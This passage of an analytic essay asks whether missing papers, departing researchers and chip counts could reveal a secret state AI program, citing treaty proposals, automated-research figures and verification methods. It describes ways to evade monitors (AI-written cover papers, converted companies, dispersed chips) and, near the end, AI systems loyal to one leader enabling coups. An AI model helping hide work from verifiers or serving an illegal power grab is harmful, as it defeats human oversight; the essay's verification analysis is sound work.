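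The FBI's review had found no link between the cases by April. SAN's *FBI probes deaths, disappearances of scientists tied to US research* reports that officials and outside experts familiar with the cases had found no evidence connecting them. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat on the committee, supported an investigation but pointed out that the country has thousands of nuclear scientists, so an enemy could do little damage by targeting ten people.

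The size of the group also affects how surprising the list is. If 100,000 people have some tie to sensitive nuclear, aerospace or defence research, and 3 in every 1,000 die each year, about 900 would die in three years, and anyone could pick ten whose deaths sounded mysterious. Murders and unexplained disappearances are much rarer than deaths overall, so they deserve more attention, but the list mixed them with everything else. It included a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose killer had also attacked a university campus, and Michael Hicks, a NASA scientist who died in 2023 at 59 and whose daughter told CNN that he had known medical problems.

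## Does publication silence still mean anything in AI research?

An outsider could now infer very little from missing papers about whether a country has a secret AI program, because the leading developers already withhold much of what matters, mostly for commercial reasons. Flerov could infer more in 1942 because nuclear physics had been an open field and American fission papers had stopped within weeks. The United States was also at peace for the first year and a half of the silence, which ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation. AI research was also open until a few years ago, but its developers became secretive gradually, and their commercial motive was well known.

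### How AI developers became less open

Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* describes how, for about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Google's competitors built on it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, was an early sign of change. It gave test results at length but left out the model's size, training data, training method and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. By early 2024, according to Semafor, top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

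Google DeepMind tightened its rules too. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes a *Financial Times* report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work that made Google's models look weak, and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*. Both accounts can be true, because a count of published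 papers doesn't show which ones were withheld.

An embargo also makes gaps hard to date. When a laboratory first imposes a six-month delay, its papers on the embargoed subject stop for six months although the research continues. Once the delay is routine, papers already waiting keep coming out for six months after the researchers move to secret work. An outsider watching a group that averages 20 papers a year would then need nearly a year after the move, instead of five and a half months, to rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

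*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best measure of what companies disclose, scored 13 AI companies out of 100. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes to the criteria and the addition of companies, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all lost points. Amazon lost 2 and Mistral lost 37. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and an outsider would want to know about both to judge what a developer was building. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems.

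Even a fairly open company can stop disclosing something for no sinister reason. AI21 Labs was among the three highest scorers in 2025, yet it no longer disclosed how much computing power it used to train its model, which it had done the year before. Such omissions are common in AI, though a similar one in nuclear physics might have interested a foreign intelligence service.

Counts of papers by company are of limited help in showing whether a company has gone silent. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, but its collection ends in March 2025, just before the news of DeepMind's restrictions, so it can't show what changed afterwards. Counts also depend on where the analyst looks. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) centres on ten leading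 AI conferences, but it had to include papers from elsewhere because OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral publish mostly through their own channels. An analyst who counted only conference papers could wrongly conclude that such a company had stopped publishing.

According to an article quoted on Roughly Daily, the researcher John Ioannidis and his team identified 317 AI "unicorns", startups worth at least a billion dollars, and searched for papers with a company researcher as first or last author. In 2015, Ioannidis had been the first to publicly question the lack of peer-reviewed studies from Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to be relying on fraudulent data. Theranos's silence was informative, but the company was hiding a technology that didn't work. A secretive AI laboratory might also have less to hide than outsiders imagine.

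### Open models from China

Chinese AI research looks very open if one counts papers. According to Stanford HAI, China leads the world in both AI publications and citations to them, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. An analyst looking for a general fall in Chinese output would not have found one.

Many Chinese companies also release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. DeepSeek and Alibaba have done this, as has Moonshot with its Kimi K3 model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and test what it can do, which is better evidence than the company's own claims. But companies can release weights without explaining how they made them. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential developers of open models, an average transparency score of only 30. DeepSeek and Alibaba did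 not send the researchers a transparency report, but neither did the American companies Anthropic and xAI.

Companies change their minds about releasing weights, and their reasons can be commercial. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, closed while it went on releasing others. A company can charge for access to its best model if nobody can download it. Baidu had long defended closed models, but it released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025, after DeepSeek's open models had become popular. A company that is losing users to free models may have to offer one. A single closed model is not by itself a sign of secret state work, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept models closed for years.

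### The probability after silence

In the invented example in the first section, silence raised the probability of a program from 5% to about 17%, because papers stopped in 80% of countries with a program and only 20% of those without. Suppose that developers in 70% of the innocent countries now withhold their papers anyway. Out of 1,000 countries, papers would still stop in 40 of the 50 that had programs, but they would also stop in 665 of the other 950:

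$$\frac{40}{40 + 665} \approx 5.7\%$$

The likelihood ratio has fallen from 4 to about 1.14, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the silence. Continued publication is also less reassuring. In the original example it lowered the probability of a secret program from 5% to a little over 1%, but now it lowers it only to 3.4%.

The 70% is a guess. It is much too high for silence across AI research as a whole, where papers still appear in huge numbers, but it may be too low for silence about how companies train their most capable models. The Information (2026) reported in June that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to publish more openly in response to the leading companies' cuts in publishing.

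An international agreement could make silence even less informative. Scher considers how to verify an agreement that bans research on more capable AI. Under such a ban, honest laboratories would stop publishing on the forbidden subjects because they had stopped working on them, and cheats would stop to avoid getting caught. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, and monitors would learn more from any papers that did appear on those subjects. Scher suggests that monitoring public research could catch people who openly break the rules, perhaps because they object to the ban. It would be much less useful against a state that wanted to keep its work secret.

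Verifiers could ask for private reports instead. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) says that companies increasingly disclose information privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws. A laboratory that has stopped publishing may therefore still be telling its own government a great deal. That helps foreign verifiers only if they can see the reports, and a government running a secret program would be the least likely to share them.

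### Rivals that go quiet together

Narrower gaps might still be informative, such as a subject disappearing from the papers of several rival companies at once. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of dropping a given subject this year for reasons of its own. If five companies decide independently, the chance that all of them drop it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

If several AI laboratories stop publishing on a method at about the same time, that is good evidence of a common cause, but the cause need not be a secret government program. Rival laboratories are rarely independent of each other. They read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to lose interest in a dead end together. They may also all stop writing about a method because it works extremely well and each wants to keep its own version secret. In that case the gap would show an outsider which method was valuable,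 without suggesting that any government was involved. The American fission papers also stopped at several universities together, long before there was a large government program.

Even a publication gap that looks like a sign of a weapons program can have an ordinary explanation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won two of its developers a Nobel Prize. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had been given other work in the past year. If they stop publishing on proteins, a distant observer will see the kind of narrow gap that secret recruitment for biological research would leave. In this case, newspapers reported that the moves were part of a change in Google's research strategy.

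If a whole country's companies stopped releasing open models, it would be harder to explain as a business decision. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek compete and have different businesses, so they would be unlikely to make the same commercial decision in the same month. If all of them stopped releasing weights at once, a government order would be the most likely reason. Outsiders would also notice easily, because they can check whether a new model is available to download, while a missing paper may never have existed.

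But a government could give that order without having a secret program. It might want to stop foreign rivals from copying the models, or criminals from using them for hacking. An agreement to limit AI might even require it. The order would look much more suspicious if the government denied giving it, or if the companies' best-known researchers also stopped publishing on permitted subjects. Continued open releases wouldn't rule out a secret program either, because a state could start one in a separate laboratory and let its companies carry on as before.

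### Papers that nobody had to write

Wartime analysts could treat a physics paper as evidence of how its author had spent the last few months. Peierls relied on this when he used the papers German physicists summarized to guess what they were working on. The inference fails once an AI system can write the paper, because the named author may have spent only an afternoon on it.

The largest demonstration so far came from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

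It is uncertain how much human work this took. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check for logical errors.

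A state that wanted to hide its scientists' absence would find this volume of papers useful even if many of them were mediocre. A laboratory of 100 scientists who average two papers each per year produces 200 a year. Releasing a stock of 722 manuscripts gradually under their names would maintain that rate for about 3.6 years.

There is no evidence that anyone has done this. OpenAI presented its manuscripts as the work of a machine and published them all at once. A state using such papers as cover would have to match each scientist's usual subjects and style, and avoid giving away anything useful. Mathematics is also unusually easy to fake this way, because a proof needs no equipment. Many AI papers report experiments, so the state would have to run them or make up the results, and other researchers might be unable to reproduce the results. Brilliant papers would also be a mistake, because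 they could reveal what the state has, as OpenAI's release made it obvious that the company had a powerful model that outsiders couldn't use. Dull papers would be safer and probably easier to produce.

AI-written papers weaken the evidence even if nobody is trying to deceive. A scientist who takes a new job can have an AI system finish a backlog of half-written papers, and so seem to be still working on the old subject for another year or two. Maps of who writes with whom also become harder to interpret. A metallurgist who once needed a uranium chemist as a co-author might ask an AI system instead, and the link an analyst was looking for would never appear.

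Successful cover could even reverse the meaning of silence. In the original example, papers stop in 20% of countries without a program. If AI-written papers left a gap in only 10% of countries with one, silence would lower the probability of a program from 5% to about 2.6%, while a full record would raise it slightly, to 5.6%. An analyst who still relied on the old percentages would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

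### AI systems as readers

AI also helps the people looking for gaps. Flerov could follow one subject in the journals available to him, while an analyst with a good language model could follow thousands of subjects in many languages, and could search theses, conference programs and job advertisements as well as journals.

AI could help analysts check whether a subject has really gone quiet, as an embarrassing episode for OpenAI shows. In October 2025 one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed. Bloom's list was in effect a specialist's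 list of missing papers, some of which were already in the literature. An analyst who thinks a subject has gone quiet can make the same mistake, especially if researchers have changed their vocabulary or moved to other journals. The mathematician Terence Tao considers literature searches the most immediate use of AI in his field.

People still have to check what AI agents find. Wan and colleagues used agents to find what companies had disclosed, and the agents found more than the team would have found otherwise, but the team reviewed every item by hand. Their task was also easier than looking for a secret program, because a person could open each document to see whether the agent was right about it, which is impossible when a paper is missing. The analyst then has to estimate how many papers should have appeared, and a language model's estimate could be stated confidently and still be wrong.

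Following more subjects also produces more false alarms. At the 2% rate assumed in the first section, an analyst who follows 20,000 subjects will find 400 innocent gaps. AI would be more useful for explaining these gaps than for finding them. It could check whether the missing authors had changed jobs, started a company or begun publishing on something else. A reader of the news about AlphaFold could have made the same check.

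Suppose that such checks explained nine out of ten innocent gaps, so that the rate of unexplained innocent gaps in the reworked example fell from 70% to 7%. An unexplained silence would then raise the probability of a program from 5% to about 38%, assuming that the checks never explain away a real program. If cover stories also explained away half of the gaps caused by real programs, the probability would be about 23%, still well above the 5.7% without the checks. Nobody seems to have tested how well AI systems perform these checks, and nine out of ten may be far too high.

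The state could use the same tools on its own scientists. It could search their publication records for gaps that a foreign analyst would notice and fill them with harmless papers. Unlike the analyst, it would know which gaps came from secret work.

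## Would researchers still have to disappear if AI systems did the work?

A state that started a secret AI program from scratch today would probably still have to take well-known researchers away from their jobs, unless it used a company where they already work. If AI systems learn to do the research, the state would need very few researchers, and outsiders would have to look for its computer chips instead of missing people. Whether outsiders would find the chips depends on how many the research takes, which is in dispute.

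A careful observer could have noticed the departures for Los Alamos because the Manhattan Project took a large share of a small group of experts, other physicists knew those experts by name, and the project moved them to a new site. South Africa's bomb engineers also moved, but they weren't famous, and nobody abroad seems to have noticed their absence.

AI researchers are scarce and many are well known, but they have much less reason to move than the Manhattan Project's scientists did. That project had no bomb laboratory to take over, so it built one in New Mexico. An AI researcher needs a connection to a data center, which can be on another continent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop states from building AI much smarter than people. The treaty has to cover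 a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The work would not require a state to move its researchers, though it might still move them to protect the secret.

### Counting AI researchers

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They think the people critical to the most advanced work probably number in the hundreds.

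Both figures are rough. For the first, they added up the contributors credited for six models, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 down to 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The total was 2,708, which they nearly doubled to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish enough detail. For the second, they cite a common belief in the field and an interview with David Luan, who headed an AI research lab at Amazon. Luan said the number of people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget was "sub-150". The pool is much larger under a looser definition, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

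Secret recruitment is harder to notice in a larger group of researchers, because more of them drop out of view for innocent reasons. Suppose that 2% of AI researchers do so each year, and that a secret program then recruits 60 of the best. Outsiders watching the 300 most important researchers would expect 6 to go missing and find 66. If they were watching all 5,000 technical staff, they would expect 100 and find 160, which should still worry them. If they were watching 70,000 conference-goers, they would expect 1,400 and find 1,460, and nobody would notice the difference.

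But an outsider would have to know which 300 people to watch. OpenAI credited 470 people for GPT-5, and a list that long doesn't show who made the important decisions. Luan could presumably name his 150, as Peierls could name the leading German physicists, but a foreign intelligence analyst might not be able to.

A state's own pool is also smaller because it can recruit only the people it can reach. The MIRI count includes 544 people credited on three Chinese models. If a Chinese program took 100 of them out of their companies, it would remove nearly a fifth of the group, and their colleagues and foreign competitors would probably notice. The real share of the Chinese pool would be lower, since the count doesn't include other Chinese companies.

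An international ban on advanced AI research would make missing researchers, like missing papers, harder to interpret. In his 2026 paper on verifying such a ban, Scher guesses that effort on the forbidden research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the number of people fell as much, at least 4,500 of the 5,000 technical staff would change jobs or subjects, most of them to obey the law. A hundred who had joined a secret program would be hard to pick out among them.

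Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to keep track of where former AI researchers work. They point to a precedent from 1994, when the International Science and Technology Center began helping former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills abroad. With a register, inspectors could ask for the name of a researcher's new employer and check it, so a researcher would no longer count as having disappeared just because they had stopped publishing.

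### A company that changes its work

A register of jobs would not help if the researchers never left their jobs. A government could order an existing AI company to continue forbidden research, or to start work on a weapon, while its staff kept their jobs and addresses and went to their usual conferences. Peierls's lecture lists would have shown every professor in his usual place. The Soviet Union and South Africa hid biological weapons work behind civilian business in much the same way.

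An AI company may be even easier to convert than a vaccine plant, because the chips that train a permitted model can also train a forbidden one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly a company can reassign its chips. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model after early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved other models onto the idle chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total barely changed.

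OpenAI made this switch for safety reasons and then published the figures. But someone outside the building who could measure only the total would have seen almost nothing. The same would be true if a company moved its chips from a commercial model to a secret one.

Converting an existing AI company to secret weapons work has risks for the state. Inspectors would look first at a company known for advanced AI, but they might never notice a new laboratory. If the government let only its own citizens work on the secret project, foreign researchers might leave as a group, and unusual departures of researchers are a traditional sign of a secret program. The company might also release fewer or weaker products than customers would expect from its staff and chips.

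Scher and colleagues propose placing American and Chinese auditors permanently inside companies that used to do advanced AI research. A milder version may exist soon. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'. Evaluators with that access should have a good chance of noticing that a large part of the staff had changed subjects. However, Anthropic volunteered for this, and a government secretly converting a company could refuse to let evaluators in.

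### How much of the research AI already does

In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the work of proposing, coding, running and judging experiments. No company claims it can do this research without people, but two have published figures on how close they are.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much its AI model, Claude, contributes to its research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index runs from 0, where AI has no part in the work, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached level 5 in any of the work measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports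 that about 30,000 AI agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps by themselves) were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

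The companies measured all this themselves, and both benefit if investors and customers believe that their AI is very capable. Anthropic built its index from internal Slack messages and other documents, which outsiders can't check. The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much faster the research goes. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a later assessment that covered October, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. Globaia's summary of the assessment includes METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

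Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a more independent test. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. For each question, they gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who had submitted the two papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups as if they were conference submissions.

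The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money for the model unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, often for the same faults that the human reviewers later found, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

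The test was small, and the reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers. But scores that low are hard to explain by bias alone. The results also fit reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that people there still choose the questions and decide which results to believe, since the agents did those tasks badly in the test.

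The failures may not last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems have to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing research is much easier than choosing what to research, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models.

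### How many people a program would still need

A secret program would still need people at present. Suppose it would take 500 researchers without AI. If AI did 26% of their work with no human help, which overstates what Anthropic reports, the program would still need 370. At 90% it would need 50, and at 99% it would need 5.

Disappearances would stop being a useful sign of a secret program long before the number of researchers it needed fell to zero. Fifty AI researchers would be easier to hide than South Africa's few hundred engineers were, especially if they stayed at their companies. The Decoder describes a scenario in which Anthropic expects companies of 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with people still setting the direction. A state could staff a weapons program run this way with a small, loyal group and might not need anyone famous.

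Scher argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems are good enough at the research. A state with a capable model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Using these copies wouldn't leave the signs that scientists leave when they quit their jobs, miss their usual conferences and stop answering letters.

The state would still have to get the model. It might build one before any agreement took effect, download one that a company had released, or steal one. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Stealing model weights would replace recruiting scientists, but nothing would go missing from the laboratory, because the company would still have the model and could keep using it.

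If no researchers had to disappear, outsiders would lose one of their two ways of noticing the program. Suppose they have a 60% chance of spotting missing researchers and, independently, a 50% chance of spotting the chips. They would miss both 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so their chance of detecting the program is 80%. Without the first sign, it falls to 50%. It may fall further, because outsiders could also have used a list of missing researchers to work out where to look for the chips.

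AI systems doing research would be easier to monitor than human scientists in one respect. Scher notes that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections. An inspector with access to the chips could use software to read everything the models running on them produced and flag forbidden research. This would work only on chips the inspector knows about, which is why Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

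### Small experiments and large ones

The number of chips that AI research needs varies enormously. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 technical innovations that went into two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one he went back to the original paper and estimated how much computing its authors had used. He expressed the capacity of their hardware in terms of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. (An amount of computing power equal to that of one such chip is called an H100-equivalent.)

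About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The transformer, probably the most important, took only eight older chips, which by Barnett's figures together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Scher considers eight H100s effectively undetectable.

But the hardware capacity required for the innovations in the study roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s, still only a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used to train the most advanced models of 2025.

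Barnett's estimates leave out a lot of computing. Published papers rarely describe the experiments that failed, and many of the innovations later needed much larger tests that the original papers did not include. He also could not study innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept secret, and he did not measure how much each innovation improved the models. Half of the innovations may therefore represent much more or much less than half of the progress.

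A state would also need chips to run the AI systems doing the research. Nobody has published how many chips Anthropic's 30,000 agents use. If one H100 could run ten agents, which is an invented figure, they would need 3,000 H100s. Scher says that running models takes relatively few chips compared with training them, and that smaller models can run on consumer hardware. At ten agents per chip, a program of 300 agents would need only 30 chips, but it might make much slower progress.

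### Whether chips would slow the research down

People who study automated AI research disagree about how far a shortage of computing power would hold it back, and whether a secret program could stay small depends on the answer. If AI researchers can make progress mainly by thinking, the state can hide a few chips in an ordinary office building. If they need huge experiments, it has to hide something closer to a factory that uses a lot of electricity.

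Small experiments can mislead, which is one reason to expect a bottleneck. Scher cites practitioners who say many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large models. Scher also cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret program without enough chips for large tests might collect hundreds of promising ideas without knowing which ones work in large models. OpenAI, which has far more chips than a hidden program would, already calls computing power a "gating factor" and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

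Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the same argument in numbers. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole project speeds up by:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose that half of a project's time goes on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments. AI that thinks and codes ten times faster makes the project only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed, unless it had more chips or needed fewer experiments. Anthropic has seen the same effect in its own coding. Claude now writes so much of the company's code that the slowest step is people reviewing it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

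However, Barnett expects researchers with few chips to run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need less computing. Nine of the 36 innovations he studied needed hardly any calculation to test, because they were faster ways of computing exactly the same result, though some of these still needed many chips for a short time. He concludes that limits on computing power alone, including American export controls on chips, are unlikely to slow progress in AI methods dramatically. AI systems would get even more out of each chip if they could plan experiments better than people.

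The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks limits on chips or energy are unlikely to stall progress, because it sees no sign of the trend flattening. This is weak evidence about a secret program, because Anthropic has kept adding chips, while a state hiding its program might have to make do with the chips it started with.

The available data can't settle the dispute. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, which might suggest that AI agents had removed a bottleneck. But the company's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so the extra chips could explain much of the increase. A better test would give the same AI agents the same research questions and very different numbers of chips, but no company seems to have published one.

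### Finding the chips

If a secret program did need a lot of computing power, outsiders would have something physical to look for. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find from its size and electricity use, and one with 10,000 can probably be found too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

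By their figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to carry out 10²⁴ calculations, the most that the draft would allow for training any model. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s running at the same efficiency would take about 12 days. In less than seven weeks, it could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about four times the limit. Training the most advanced models of 2025 took up to 100 times the limit, which would take the same chips more than three years. A program that outsiders might well miss could therefore build a useful model, but it would struggle to match the largest companies unless its AI researchers found much more efficient methods.

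A state could also spread its chips out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that improvements in distributed training, in which chips in different places train one model together, could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each work as one large site. They recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centers. This should be practical for new chips because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, though China is developing its own supply.

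Buying AI chips is much weaker evidence of a secret program than buying distilled calcium was in 1947, because banks, hospitals, universities and film studios have innocent uses for the chips. The technicians who build data centers are poor evidence for the same reason. A secret site would need them, but there are many of them, and most are building ordinary data centers. Without an agreement, a new data center has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it is about as likely to be built whether or not there is a secret program.

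An agreement that made states declare their chips would change this, because an undeclared data center would be a violation whatever it was for. Inspectors could then keep accounts, as the IAEA did with South Africa's uranium, and compare the chips a country had received with the chips they could count. But small errors would again matter. If a country had a million H100-equivalents and its records were wrong by 1%, inspectors could not account for 10,000 of them, enough for ten hidden sites of the size that Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could find.

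## Who could testify about a program run largely by AI systems?

A secret AI program would still have human witnesses, such as the people directing it and the technicians maintaining its chips. But there might be only a few dozen, and the state could choose them for their loyalty. The AI systems would also leave very detailed records, which would be excellent evidence if inspectors could get them. A model's statements about its work would be much weaker evidence, because the state could have trained the model to make them.

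### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check that a country is keeping to an AI agreement. Three use features of the chips or devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These three could start soonest because they need no new technology, and they all rely on how hard it is for a large group of people to keep a secret. OpenAI, for example, credited 287 people for GPT-4, and that figure leaves out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

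A whistleblower needs a reporting channel that the state can't block. Encrypted messages may not be enough in a country that puts cameras in the room or tampers with the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the foreign verifiers control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell who had talked.

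Some employees might have useful information without knowing that anything was wrong. At the office, they could read what their employer had declared about their work, on a screen hidden from both sides' representatives, and say whether it was true. An engineer who had spent March training a model would notice if the company had declared the chips idle that month. The company could try to keep such people away, but the verifiers could look for missing names in publications and on social media. They could also test whether the employees who came knew what people in their jobs ought to know.

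Baker and colleagues admit that all of this might fail against a determined state, which might divide the work so finely and choose such loyal people that everyone involved would lie.

Interviews can draw information from people who don't mean to reveal anything, for instance when two colleagues give different accounts of the same project, but they are less useful when the staff lie well. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organization RAND, expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98% accuracy, if inspectors interviewed 500 people, of whom 5 were lying, the system would catch about 5 liars and wrongly accuse about 10 honest people. Baker and colleagues don't recommend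 developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the suspect's permission. A country with few spies of its own could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. But other countries would find it hard to check what an agency told them, just as the Americans struggled to check Germany's reports from Curveball.

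The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give strong legal protection to employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who blow the whistle, and to their families. Countries would have to prevent retaliation, treat secrecy contracts that forbid whistleblowing as void, and offer asylum and safe travel. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. Protecting families could make a difference, since the engineer who exposed Iraq's calutrons had gone back to Iraq to get his family out.

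Scher and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gave whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, in awards worth 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Rewards also attract people with invented stories, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that have been independently confirmed.

The draft treaty would allow inspections to confirm such claims. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, making it harder to truck evidence away as Iraq did in 1991. But every member of the treaty's executive council, including the United States and China, would have to agree to an inspection. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, so a whistleblower's claims might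 be hardest to check in the two countries most able to run a large secret program.

The draft also lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few people would accuse their government in front of its officials. An earlier proposal by Scher and Thiergart seems better on this point, because it would hold interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety.

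### When AI systems replace the staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that automation will remove the people who might refuse an order or report it. They are writing about small groups seizing power, but the argument also applies to secret programs. Leaders who want something illegal done have always needed other people to do it, and some have refused, resigned or talked. AI systems loyal to one leader could develop new weapons without human workers who might object. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

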